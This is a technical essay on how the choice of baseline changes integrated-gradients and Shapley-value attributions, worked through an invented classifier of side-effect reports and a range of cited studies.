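The heading counts towards "non-serious", as some headings did in the Swedish classifiers. The weights and all the frequencies below are made up. The report to explain contains the heading but neither of the two words, so we write it as (0, 0, 1). Its logit is −3, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.05 that the report is serious, so the classifier labels it non-serious.

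### Dividing up a linear score

This score is linear, which means that each feature adds its weight times its value, whatever the other features are. Integrated gradients and Shapley values then give the same result. The gradient for feature $i$ is its weight $w_i$ at every point between the baseline and the input, so integrated gradients multiply $w_i$ by the change in the feature. For Shapley values, switching feature $i$ from its baseline value to its actual value changes the score by the same amount in every order. Both methods therefore give

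$$a_i = w_i\,(x_i - x'_i)$$

With $m$ reference reports instead of one baseline, we average these shares:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} w_i\,\big(x_i - x'^{(k)}_i\big) = w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}'_i)$$

Here $\bar{x}'_i$ is the mean of feature $i$ over the references, so averaging over a thousand reports gives the same answer as using a single baseline made of their means. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives this formula, but points out that the mean of a yes-or-no feature may have no natural interpretation. For example, a mean of 0.5 for a heading matches no real report, because a report either contains the heading or doesn't.

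The formula applies when the method fills in absent features without regard to the ones that remain. Averaging instead over cases that resemble the input can give quite different results, even for a linear model. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trained a linear model on diabetes data, and the model used only three of the ten features. Averaging over similar cases still gave the seven unused features non-zero shares.

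### The non-serious report

Suppose that 40% of all reports are serious. "Hospitalised" appears in 70% of serious reports and 10% of non-serious ones, "fainted" in 50% and 10%, and the heading in 20% and 70%. The table explains the report (0, 0, 1) from four baselines:

| Baseline | Baseline values | Logit at the baseline | "Hospitalised" | "Fainted" | Heading | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
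| Empty report | (0, 0, 0) | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Mean of non-serious reports | (0.1, 0.1, 0.7) | −2.2 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Mean of all reports | (0.34, 0.26, 0.5) | −0.96 | −1.02 | −0.52 | −0.5 | −2.04 |
| Mean of serious reports | (0.7, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.9 | −2.1 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −3.9 |

Completeness holds in every row. With the mean of the non-serious reports as the baseline, for example, the shares add up to −3 − (−2.2) = −0.8. Reversing all the signs gives the explanation for "non-serious".

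With the empty baseline, the heading gets all the credit for the non-serious prediction, and an assessor would conclude that the classifier relied on something irrelevant. With the mean of the serious reports as the baseline, the absence of "hospitalised" gets more than half of the credit and the heading about a fifth, so the same prediction looks medically sensible. The explanations differ because the first compares the report with an empty page and the second with a typical serious report.

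The mean of the non-serious reports gives the smallest shares overall. This report is fairly typical of its class, so there is little difference to explain.

The shares also depend on the mix of references. The shares for all reports are a weighted average of those for the two classes, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. If fewer than a third of the references are serious, the heading gets more credit than the missing "fainted". Above a third, the order reverses. Balancing the reference set, with equal numbers from each class, could therefore change the ranking of the features even if the classifier stays the same.

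Even an "empty" baseline depends on how someone coded the features. Suppose that the third feature is 1 if the heading is missing. The same classifier then has the formula

$$z = -3 + 3\,(\text{hospitalised}) + 2\,(\text{fainted}) + 1\,(\text{no heading})$$

The report is now (0, 0, 0), the same as an all-zero baseline, so every share is 0. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* gives a similar example, in which being male has a share of either 0 or −10 depending on whether the data codes men as 0 or 1. Sundararajan and Najmi require that a feature's zero point not affect its share. Both methods meet this requirement if the baseline is recoded along with the data, in this case to (0, 0, 1). The problem comes from using all zeros out of habit. A mean baseline avoids it, because the mean changes with the coding.

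### Two baselines at a probability of 0.5

Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, hold that a baseline must by definition lie on the decision boundary, where the classifier prefers neither class. With a threshold of 0.5, this means a logit of 0. Two possible reports in the example have exactly this logit:

| Baseline | "Hospitalised" | "Fainted" | Heading | Sum |
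|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fainted" only, (0, 1, 0) | 0 | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| "Hospitalised" and the heading, (1, 0, 1) | −3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

The attributions must sum to −3 in both rows, but the two explanations have no feature in common. The first divides the −3 between the missing "fainted" and the heading, while the second assigns all of it to the missing "hospitalised". The heading's influence doesn't appear in the second explanation because the heading is present in both the report and the baseline. A baseline probability of 0.5 determines the total to be explained, but not how it is divided among the features.

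If features can also take values between 0 and 1, every point where 3(hospitalised) + 2(fainted) − (heading) = 2 is a possible baseline. Morasso and colleagues recognise that they have to choose among these points. Their algorithm samples the decision boundary and then selects one point for each input by a criterion set in advance. In this example, that criterion would determine whether the explanation given to the assessor includes the heading.

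### The serious report

Now take a report that contains both words and no heading, (1, 1, 0). Its logit is 3, a probability of about 0.95.

| Baseline | "Hospitalised" | "Fainted" | Heading | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty report | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Mean of non-serious reports | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 5.2 |
| Mean of all reports | 1.98 | 1.48 | 0.5 | 3.96 |
| Mean of serious reports | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.1 |

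When the baseline is the average non-serious report, the missing heading contributes 0.7 towards "serious", so absent features can support positive predictions too. The empty baseline hides this effect. The finding is unwelcome because a missing heading gives no information about the patient, but it correctly describes the classifier.

Replacing the empty baseline with the non-serious mean changes the three shares by −0.3, −0.2 and +0.7 for both the serious and the non-serious report. For any two baselines, the change is the same for every report, because the difference between $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$ and $w_i(x_i - x''_i)$ does not contain $x_i$. The change matters more for the non-serious report because its shares from the empty baseline were small. The words "hospitalised" and "fainted" are still the main explanation of the serious report, but the heading is no longer the only explanation of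 the non-serious one.

The three shares of the serious report exceed the corresponding shares of the non-serious report by 3, 2 and 1, whichever baseline we use for both. No share changes sign either, because as long as the baseline values lie between 0 and 1, a missing feature with a positive weight can never count towards "serious" in this model, and a present one can never count against it.

### The rule with five criteria

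The seriousness definition is a nonlinear function that outputs 1 if a reaction meets at least one of the five criteria and 0 if it meets none. The reaction in this example meets none.

If all five criteria are absent in the baseline, every Shapley value is 0, because the reaction and the baseline are identical. This is consistent with the argument from absence, since the reaction meets no criterion that an explanation could name.

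From a baseline where all five criteria are present, the output falls from 1 to 0, so the shares add up to −1. If we remove the criteria one at a time, the output stays at 1 until we remove the last one, which receives the whole −1. Each criterion comes last in a fifth of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of −0.2. The result also follows from two of the properties that Sundararajan and Najmi list. Efficiency, their name for completeness, fixes the total at −1. Symmetry requires equal shares, because the rule treats all five criteria alike and they all change from 1 to 0.

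The equal shares come from comparing the reaction with one that was fatal, life-threatening and disabling, led to a hospital stay and involved a birth defect, all at once. A baseline that meets only the hospital criterion gives that criterion −1 and the others 0. Now suppose that 60% of serious reactions involve only a hospital stay, 20% only a threat to life and 20% both. Averaging the Shapley values over these baselines gives −0.7 for the hospital stay, −0.3 for the threat to life and 0 for the other three criteria.

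A mean baseline no longer gives the same answer. The means are 0.8 for the hospital stay and 0.4 for the threat to life, and the rule has no output for 80% of a hospital stay. One way to extend it to such values is

$$F(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{5}(1 - x_i)$$

This agrees with the rule whenever each $x_i$ is 0 or 1. At the mean baseline, however, the output is 1 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88, although every serious reaction has an output of 1. The shares become −0.64 and −0.24. Integrated gradients gives the same shares because, as *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) notes, the two methods agree for multilinear functions, which are linear in each variable when the others are held fixed.

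### Words that change each other's meaning

Completeness also holds when the score is nonlinear. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves this for both methods, with mild smoothness conditions for integrated gradients. We can therefore still check the total, but the simple formula for each feature no longer holds.

Converting the logit to a probability makes little difference in the example. The probability falls by 0.453 from the baseline that contains only "fainted". The missing "fainted" accounts for 0.302 of that drop under integrated gradients and 0.301 under Shapley values, and the heading accounts for 0.151 under both.

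Interactions between words have a larger effect. Suppose that the classifier has a fourth feature, "sent home", which matters only in combination with "hospitalised" and then lowers the logit by 4. A report that says "nearly hospitalised, but sent home" has a logit of −2 + 3 − 4 = −3. These are its shares from three baselines:

| Baseline | "Hospitalised" | "Sent home" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither phrase | +1 | −2 | −1 |
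| "Hospitalised" only | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| "Sent home" only | −1 | 0 | −1 |

In the first row, each phrase gets half of the −4. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2020) show in *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* that integrated gradients split the joint effect of two features equally in this way. "Sent home" changes from absent to present in both of the first two rows, but its share doubles because the baseline value of another word is different. "Hospitalised" changes sign because adding it to an empty report raises the score, while adding it to a report that already contains "sent home" lowers the score from −2 to −3. In a model with interactions, the baseline can therefore determine whether a word appears as evidence for or against seriousness.

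### How far real attributions move

Experiments confirm that attributions can change a lot, although few measure the change directly. *VARSHAP* (2025) changed the relationship between features and outcome in only one group of an artificial dataset, far from the point being explained. The Shapley value of one feature at that point went from positive to negative. It also changed sign when the true formula replaced the trained network, so the change is unlikely to be an accident of training. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) took one sample from each of four time-series datasets, changed the reference set ten times while keeping everything else fixed, and compared the attributions. KernelSHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values, was the most sensitive of the six methods. Methods that combine features into groups were mostly more stable, but four samples are too few to say how much attributions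 typically change.

According to *RelShap* (2026), drawing the references from the training data instead of the full dataset makes a negligible difference, as long as the two have similar distributions. The same is true for the invented classifier, because two large random samples of all reports would have nearly the same means. Replacing such a sample with only serious reports changes the means substantially.

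Averaging can also hide how much attributions change with the baseline. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) explained a classifier that detects depression from electrical brain activity, using recordings from 70 patients and 70 healthy people. The ranking of the 19 electrodes remained much the same when the baseline for integrated gradients changed, but the comparison dropped the signs of the attributions and averaged them over time, segments and people. The paper also describes the alternative baseline inconsistently, as random noise in the methods and as specific to each person in the results. The finding supports using integrated gradients to identify which electrodes matter in general, but it is weak evidence that the explanation of one healthy person's result would stay the same with a different baseline.

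In the Swedish study, changing the baseline changed even scores averaged over many reports. When Dürlich and colleagues used real reports instead of placeholder tokens as references, the average score of the assessors' filter terms about doubled for KB-BERT, from 0.035 to 0.072, but fell for SweDeClin-BERT, from 0.063 to 0.042. Part of this could be noise, because expected gradients were unstable.

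Most of the other recent comparisons measure how good the explanations are, not how much they change with the baseline. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) explained 500 photographs and scored the results with DiffID, a measure based on adding and removing the highest-ranked pixels. Ordinary integrated gradients, which follows a straight path from the baseline to the input, scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with the mean colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. The paper's own method follows a different path, and its scores varied only between 0.314 and 0.345. Part of the sensitivity to the baseline therefore comes from the straight path, and a method can reduce it without settling which baseline is right.

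*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) found no consistent winner among twelve baselines. On EVA-02, one of its networks, a baseline made by shuffling blocks of the image had the best AIC score and the worst deletion score. The deletion test removes the highest-ranked pixels and checks how much of the prediction remains, so lower is better. The shuffled baseline scored 0.659, while the other eleven scored between 0.537 and 0.564.

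For text, *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compared four baselines. Mask tokens, which Dürlich and colleagues used for three of their classifiers, gave the smallest numerical errors. Zeros gave slightly larger errors, and padding tokens and average vectors gave the largest. Smaller errors are a good practical reason to prefer mask tokens when computing the integral, but they do not make a comparison with a row of masks more meaningful to an assessor.

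Quality scores are not an independent way to choose between baselines, because tests such as deletion need a baseline themselves to replace the removed pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that the choice of replacement affects the result even for a linear model. If the replacement is zero, integrated gradients is among the methods with the best possible deletion score. If it is uniform random noise, the best methods are two that use only gradients, without multiplying them by the distance from a baseline. A high score may therefore mean only that the test and the explanation represent absence in the same way.

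## What it means for a baseline to be neutral

Since quality scores cannot settle the choice of baseline, many researchers choose on principle and start from an input that they consider neutral. "Neutral" can mean three different things, however:

- A blank baseline carries no information, like an all-black image or a row of mask tokens.
- An undecided baseline has a score that favours neither class, usually a probability of 0.5.
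- An ordinary baseline is an average or typical case.

People often call a baseline "neutral" without specifying which sense they mean. For example, *XAI-Units* (2025), a collection of tests for attribution methods, uses zero as its default baseline because people typically consider zero neutral.

### Blank, undecided and ordinary

Suppose that a classifier screens brain scans, and that one scan in 100 shows a tumour. These inputs are each neutral in a different sense:

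| Input | Information about the brain | Probability of "tumour" | How common it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-black image | None | Hard to predict | Never occurs in practice |
| Scan with an ambiguous shadow | Plenty | 0.5 | Rare |
| Typical healthy scan | Plenty | 0.01 | Very common |

Even in theory, a blank input should not have a probability of 0.5 unless the two classes are equally common. By Bayes' theorem, the logit of an ideal classifier of side-effect reports is

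$$\ln\frac{P(\text{serious} \mid \text{text})}{P(\text{non-serious} \mid \text{text})} = \ln\frac{P(\text{serious})}{P(\text{non-serious})} + \ln\frac{P(\text{text} \mid \text{serious})}{P(\text{text} \mid \text{non-serious})}$$

A text that carries no information is equally likely in both classes, so its probability of being serious depends only on the proportions of the classes. About 37% of the Swedish training reports were serious, which gives a blank text a probability of 0.37. To reach 0.5, a text has to be 1.7 times as likely among serious reports as among non-serious ones, so a report with a probability of 0.5 already contains some evidence of seriousness.

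*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which explains classifiers of tissue slides, reports that the dataset mean, an ordinary choice of baseline, often favours the more common class. In most screening tasks, that class is the negative one.

In some networks, a blank input does produce an undecided output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that if a network has no biases and its activation functions pass through the origin, an all-zero input gives an output of exactly 0 for every class, so all classes are equally probable. Most networks have biases, but Ancona and colleagues found that the outputs are often near zero anyway, and they call zero a reasonable, if arbitrary, baseline. A bias can also encode the classifier's default. In the model that Carton and colleagues trained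 to find personal attacks, for example, an empty input is meant to favour the negative class.

### The advice to start near zero

Sundararajan and colleagues use "neutral" to describe the prediction at the baseline, and give the black image in object recognition as an example of such a baseline. They advise choosing a baseline with a near-zero score, and say it should also convey a complete absence of signal.

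"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" requires a baseline to contain no signal, in addition to having a score near zero, because an image full of features can also score zero. For example, a tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope can give it a score of zero for "elephant". If this photograph were the baseline, its own features would affect the attributions. A black image avoids the problem, and so does an image of random noise, although according to the paper black may show edges more cleanly.

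The advice to choose a baseline with a near-zero score suits a network that distinguishes 1,000 classes of object. A blank image gives no evidence for any class, so the network can assign each one a probability of about 0.001, which is near zero. With only two classes, a near-zero probability of "serious" is a confident prediction of "non-serious", so a baseline with that score already belongs to the negative class.

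This leaves very little to explain in a non-serious prediction. The table shows the sum of the attributions for two reports, with the probability of "serious" as the output:

| Probability at the baseline | Non-serious report (probability 0.05) | Serious report (probability 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | +0.03 | +0.93 |
| 0.5 | −0.45 | +0.45 |

With the near-zero baseline, the attributions of the non-serious report add up to a small positive number, so its words count slightly towards "serious" overall, even though the classifier gives a 95% probability that it is non-serious. This is correct as a comparison with the baseline, but it doesn't explain to an assessor why the report is non-serious. Like the argument from absence, the method treats "non-serious" as what remains when there is no signal. The same baseline works well for the serious report, because the attributions account for nearly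 the whole output.

A baseline output near zero is a confident negative prediction if the output is a probability, but a logit near zero corresponds to a probability near 0.5, which favours neither class. Sundararajan and colleagues, who advise choosing a baseline with an output near zero, define the output as a number between 0 and 1, but later papers apply their advice to other outputs. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* still recommends a baseline output as close to zero as possible, so that the attributions add up to the output itself.

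### An empty molecule with a probability of 0.5

Researchers can also train a model to be undecided about a blank input. McCloskey, Taly and colleagues did this in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018), with networks that predict whether a molecule binds to a protein. They made up 16 rules for binding, such as "contains a phenyl ring" or "contains no primary amine" (both are small, common groups of atoms). They then labelled real molecules by these rules and checked whether integrated gradients pointed to the right atoms.

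Their baseline was an empty molecule, with every feature of its atoms and pairs of atoms set to zero. They wanted this input to be uninformative and the networks to be undecided about it, and found that they had to train the networks for this. Each training step used 99 examples: 33 real molecules, 33 empty molecules labeled 1, and 33 empty molecules labeled 0.

The contradictory labels work because of how networks learn from errors. If the network gives the empty molecule a probability $p$, its average loss on these examples under the usual loss function is

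$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln p - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 - p)$$

This is smallest at $p = 0.5$. McCloskey and colleagues consider 0.5 the ideal neutral point because it is far from the values near 1 and 0 that the networks predict for real molecules. The prediction then moves from uncertainty to certainty on the way from the baseline to a real molecule of either class.

The networks classified new molecules almost perfectly. To evaluate the attributions, McCloskey and colleagues measured how reliably the atoms named in a rule ranked above the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For fragments that had to be absent, they first reversed the signs of the attributions. Attributions for the rule "no primary amine" scored 0.97 with one type of network and 1.0 with the other, but those for "naphthalene and no primary amine" scored only 0.89 and 0.77.

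A score for a forbidden fragment can only come from molecules that contain it, because a missing fragment has no atoms to rank. The high scores therefore show only that an amine counts against binding when it is present. In a molecule without an amine, its absence cannot receive credit, because the missing atoms are zero in both the molecule and the baseline. The rise from 0.5 to almost 1 has to be credited to the atoms that are present, just as the red and blue pixels received the credit in the green-pixel experiment.

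The baseline, an empty molecule, contains no primary amine, so it should bind under the rule "no primary amine", yet the network learned to output 0.5 for it. This makes sense only if "empty" means that we know nothing about the molecule, not that it has no atoms.

An empty side-effect report can be treated as non-serious by default or as undecided. If it is non-serious by default, its predicted probability of being serious should be near 0. If it is undecided, 0.5 or the overall proportion of serious reports would be more suitable. Someone has to decide what an empty report means before training the classifier on such reports.

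Training on empty inputs also changes the classifier. Two thirds of the examples in McCloskey and colleagues' training steps were not molecules. This did little harm on their artificial task. But a triage classifier already in use would need retraining, and the explanations would then describe the new classifier.

### Baselines at the decision threshold

In *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) leave the model unchanged and look for an input that gives a neutral output. The model is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple neural network made of fully connected layers. They call an output value $\alpha$ neutral if the user's decision depends on whether the output is above or below it. If a bank refuses loans when the risk of default is above 20%, the neutral value is 0.2, not 0.5.

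Defining a neutral baseline as one whose output equals the decision threshold makes the attributions easy to interpret, because they add up to the difference between the output and the threshold. It also makes neutrality depend on the threshold the user chooses. If the Swedish agency lowered its threshold to catch more serious reports, every baseline and explanation would change, even though the classifier stayed the same. That is reasonable when explaining the decision, but not when explaining the score.

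Many inputs usually lie exactly on the threshold, including two very different reports in the invented three-feature example. Izzo and colleagues narrow down the choice with what they call fair baselines. For a network with a single layer, let $\theta_j$ be the weight of feature $j$, and let $C_j^{-1}(p)$ be the value that a proportion $p$ of the cases do not exceed. A fair baseline has the values

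$$x'_j = \begin{cases} C_j^{-1}(p) & \text{if } \theta_j > 0 \\ C_j^{-1}(1 - p) & \text{if } \theta_j \le 0 \end{cases}$$

with the same $p$ for every feature. At $p = 0$, each feature has the value that lowers the output most, and at $p = 1$ the value that raises it most. If the output changes continuously in between, it must pass through $\alpha$ somewhere, and the algorithm increases $p$ in small steps until it gets there.

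Suppose a model of loan defaults has the logit $z = \text{debt} - 2\,(\text{income}) - 1$, where both features follow a standard normal distribution. If debt is $q$ standard deviations above its mean, a fair baseline has income $q$ standard deviations below its mean, so $z = 3q - 1$, which is 0 at $q = 1/3$. The baseline is then a fairly ordinary customer, at the 63rd percentile for debt and the 37th for income, to whom the model gives a 50% probability of default.

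The proof assumes that the features are continuous, and the method can fail for yes-or-no features. In the invented classifier of side-effect reports, the fair baselines are, in order of increasing $p$, (0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), with logits of −3, −2, 1 and 3. The logit jumps from −2 to 1, so no fair baseline has a predicted probability of 0.5.

For deeper networks, Izzo and colleagues treat every unit as a small single-layer network and work backwards from the output. Each unit has its own neutral value, so this produces a set of baselines for different parts of the first layer. A user would then have no single reference case to look at when judging whether the comparison makes sense. The computation needed for the search also grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers, which rules the method out for large language models.

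They compared their baseline with four others: zeros, averages, random cases from the data, and the case furthest from the input. One test used 100 artificial datasets with five independent features each, and the other used records of credit card customers. The table summarises the results:

| Test | Artificial data | Credit card data |
|---|---|---|
| Remove features and measure how far the logit is from 0 | Only the threshold baseline led steadily to 0 | Only the threshold baseline led steadily to 0 |
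| Replace the top features by averages, retrain and measure the loss of performance | Random cases best, followed by zeros and the threshold baseline | Threshold baseline best |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks. The test removes a feature by setting it to its baseline value, and the threshold baseline has a logit of 0 by construction, so the test must end at 0 and only the steady decline before that is a finding. The retraining test is more independent, and Izzo and colleagues conclude from it that random cases rank features about as well as their own baseline does. The main advantage of a threshold baseline is therefore its interpretation rather than a better ranking.

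### The nearest undecided case

In their 2025 guidelines, Morasso and colleagues choose among the undecided inputs in another way. They recommend a baseline that is on the decision boundary, within the range of the data, and as close as possible to the case being explained. They want it close because a long path may cross the boundary several times and collect gradients from parts of the boundary that are unrelated to the case.

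Morasso and colleagues' search starts at a known case and steps towards a randomly chosen case from the class to which the classifier currently assigns the lower probability. The steps get smaller as the probability approaches 0.5. Repeating the search gives many points on the boundary, and the user takes the nearest. Because the search always steps towards real cases, it tends to stay near the data. On a simple dataset with two features, the points matched the boundary found by an exact method. However, all the datasets were artificial, including one of 2,500 simulated brain images, and they name this as their main limitation.

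*FairFS* (2026), which selects features for recommender systems, also aims for a baseline that is on the boundary and close to the sample. It says that negative cases far outnumber positive ones in this field and bias the boundary towards the negative cases, which makes the baseline hard to measure accurately. It uses a smoothed version of the sample instead.

In Morasso and colleagues' experiments, attributions from the nearest boundary point were all positive for the predicted class, which they regard as an advantage. A linear model shows what this costs. With the logit $z(x)$ and the weights $w$, the nearest point with a logit of 0 and the attributions from it are

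$$x' = x - \frac{z(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w \qquad\qquad a_i = w_i\,(x_i - x'_i) = \frac{w_i^2}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,z(x)$$

The squared weights cannot be negative, so every attribution has the sign of the logit. Each feature also gets the same proportion of the total in every case. In the invented classifier, with weights of 3, 2 and −1, "hospitalised" gets 64%, "fainted" 29% and the heading 7%. The serious report with both words and the non-serious report with neither have logits of 3 and −3, so their explanations are identical except for the sign.

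Using the nearest undecided report as the baseline gives credit to missing words, which a blank baseline cannot do. But in a linear model, it never shows evidence against the prediction. If a patient writes that the hospital sent them home, the word "hospital" should count against "non-serious", but this baseline would hide that. Deep networks are not linear, so the effect will be less extreme, but the consistently positive attributions in the experiments suggest it remains.

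In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) obtained a formula of the same kind. They explain predictions through concepts such as stripes instead of pixels. They list black images, white images and inputs with a neutral prediction as separate kinds of uninformative baseline. For the last layer of a binary classifier with a baseline at 0.5, a concept's score is a squared number multiplied by $p - 0.5$, so all concepts support whichever class the classifier predicts.

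### Zero is also a value

A blank baseline has to consist of actual values, which can also occur in real cases. Ancona and colleagues call this an inherent ambiguity, because the same value can be a valid input or a placeholder for a missing feature. If the baseline for a laboratory result is 0, the method can't distinguish a patient whose result was 0 from one who never had the test. The result gets no credit in either case because it equals the baseline.

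Izzo and colleagues make the same objection to using zeros as the baseline for yes-or-no features, because every absent feature then automatically has an attribution of 0. If a negative class differs mainly in the features it lacks, a zero baseline removes most of the explanation. They also note that zero is the average when features are standardised. A row of zeros can therefore represent a case with no features present in one dataset and an average case in another.

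In physics, a baseline of zero can be far from neutral. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) explains networks that simulate physical systems, such as water seeping through porous rock. Setting a region's permeability to zero makes the rock there watertight rather than removing the region from the simulation.

In their experiments with handwritten digits, Ancona and colleagues coded the background as −1 and the pen strokes as 1, and used a baseline of 0, which is mid-grey. For an image of a zero, integrated gradients gave high attributions to the empty space in the middle. The absence of a stroke there may well be a good clue, since it helps to distinguish a 0 from other digits. They then replaced pixels one after another, starting with those each method ranked highest. At first, the output changed more when they followed the ranking from a simpler method that tests each pixel separately. After about 20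 pixels, it changed more with the ranking from integrated gradients, so the empty centre was probably important as a whole. If they had used the background value of −1 as the baseline, these pixels would have received no credit.

*Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) learned the baseline values from the model instead of choosing them by hand. Different starting values led to nearly the same result. On a digit task with known correct answers, the attributions were more accurate than those from zeros, averages or blurred images. More recent comparisons make a universally best value seem less likely. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, the effects of twelve baselines depended on the network. On a quality measure called ISC, where higher is better, uniform noise scored 0.618 and zeros 0.591 with EVA-02, but noise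 scored 0.455 and zeros 0.489 with ResNet101.

### Placeholders for words

Training hardly constrains a classifier's output on inputs unlike its training data, so the score of a blank input can be more or less accidental. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* warns that a vector of zeros may carry an unintended meaning in its network for tissue slides. Even a value that is supposed to mean "nothing" can acquire a meaning, as when the malware detector treated padding as a slight sign of malware.

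Text makes this problem worse because it has no obvious equivalent of a black image. Researchers mostly use one of these baselines:

- A vector of zeros in place of each word. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a valid input, but argue that training leaves unimportant words with small vectors, so zero represents complete unimportance.
- The average of all word vectors, which need not correspond to any word.
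- The padding token, which fills up short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length.
- The mask token, which marks a hidden word that a language model has to guess during training.
- The unknown-word token, which stands for text that is not in the vocabulary.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) treats the baseline as one of several settings for integrated gradients. It combines two baselines, two outputs (the probability and the logit) and two step counts, giving eight versions of the method.

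*How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no recognisable pattern in its attributions and suggested that a zero baseline may not suit word vectors. However, in the 2025 comparison of four text baselines, zeros produced only slightly larger numerical errors than mask tokens.

Two papers recommend the mask token over the padding token as a baseline, for opposite reasons. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues that the padding vector is untrained, so it could happen to lie close to a word with a particular meaning. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) suggests that training may have changed the padding vector. Which is true depends on the model, but padding cannot be relied on to be neutral in either case. Both papers argue that the mask token does not favor particular words because it has replaced so many of them. That does not make it neutral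 between two classes, since a classifier may associate a typical unknown word with one of them.

*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* also measured a model's output for texts made up entirely of placeholders:

| Placeholder | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Padding | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

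The paper presents this as support for mask tokens, whose output is close to zero for longer texts. Outputs above 1 cannot be probabilities. If they are logits of a binary classifier, 25 masks give a probability of 0.51, which is close to even, but a single mask gives 0.80. A row of masks can therefore be neutral for a long report but clearly biased for a short one. The Swedish baselines were as long as the reports, so the baseline output for "sore arm for two days" may have been quite different from that for a full-page account.

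Dürlich and colleagues used mask tokens as baselines for their three BERT classifiers and unknown-word tokens for GPT-SW3. The difference is probably because BERT models learn by guessing masked words, whereas GPT models learn by predicting the next word and normally have no mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) supports using mask tokens for models trained with them. Its own model was trained with many words replaced by masks, so the path from the mask to the word passes through inputs familiar to the model. Models that predict the next word have no such trained baseline. According to the paper, zeros and padding are unsuitable for them because they never learned to treat either as an absence of information. By this reasoning, the attributions for GPT-SW3 rest on a weaker baseline than those for the BERT classifiers.

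Mask tokens are not fully familiar to the BERT classifiers either. Ordinary BERT training masks only some of the words in a text, and the model uses the rest to guess them, so a report consisting only of masks is unlike the texts used in that training. Sequential integrated gradients reduces this problem by masking one word at a time and leaving the others in place. But the attributions then no longer add up to a single total, and they can miss redundant evidence. If a report mentions both a death and a hospital stay, and either would be enough for "serious", masking one changes very little, so both words receive almost no credit.

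With any of these placeholders, the explanation contains one number for each word in the report and none for words that are missing. This limitation matters especially for the negative class. If the classifier labels the report about the sore arm non-serious because "hospital" does not appear, any credit for this goes to "sore", "arm" and the other words that do appear. Changing the placeholder can change how much credit those words get, but it cannot add "hospital" to the explanation.

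### Reporting the choice

Recent guidelines mostly call for researchers to disclose their baseline rather than look for one that is neutral for everyone. *OperatorSHAP* recommends reporting the baseline with the attributions, because different baselines answer different questions and their results need not even be correlated. In its tests, switching between zeros and averages made no meaningful difference to how faithful the explanations were to the model. This is consistent with the recommendation, since two explanations can both be faithful and still answer different questions. The paper also recommends averages where zero is physically impossible.

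Sarpong and Commey go further and argue that every feature attribution method makes assumptions. They trace the differences between methods to five choices, including the reference and what it means for a feature to be absent, and propose a ten-item checklist for papers that report attributions. A checklist would stop authors from calling a baseline neutral without explanation, though it can't determine which baseline is right.

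For a binary classifier, the most useful single addition would be the probability of the positive class at the baseline, which takes one extra run of the model to compute. An assessor who knows that the baseline for a non-serious report already had a probability of 0.02 can see that the attributions explain almost none of the prediction, even if the software highlights many words.

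## Explaining by contrast with the non-serious class

Someone who asks why a report is serious usually wants to know why it is serious rather than non-serious. In that case, the baseline can consist of real non-serious reports instead of being neutral, so that the attributions show what sets this report apart from them. Dürlich and colleagues suggest that rethinking the contrast between the two classes may help favour medically relevant features over form and writing style.

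### Facts and foils

This view comes from the theory of contrastive explanation, which includes Lipton's account of facts and foils. *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (Sipple and Youssef, 2022) takes two points from Tim Miller's review of social science research on explanation: good explanations are contrastive, and people understand an explanation better when it includes an event that could have happened instead.

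In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) add, drawing on cognitive psychology, that people explain surprising outcomes by comparing them with normal ones, and that the comparison has to be relevant. For example, if software gives a student's work a B+, people would compare it with work that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all the work handed in.

With only two classes, the foil for a serious report must come from the non-serious class, but it could be any report in that class. A sore arm and a night of vomiting can both be non-serious, and the explanation for a heart attack report changes depending on which of them it is compared with.

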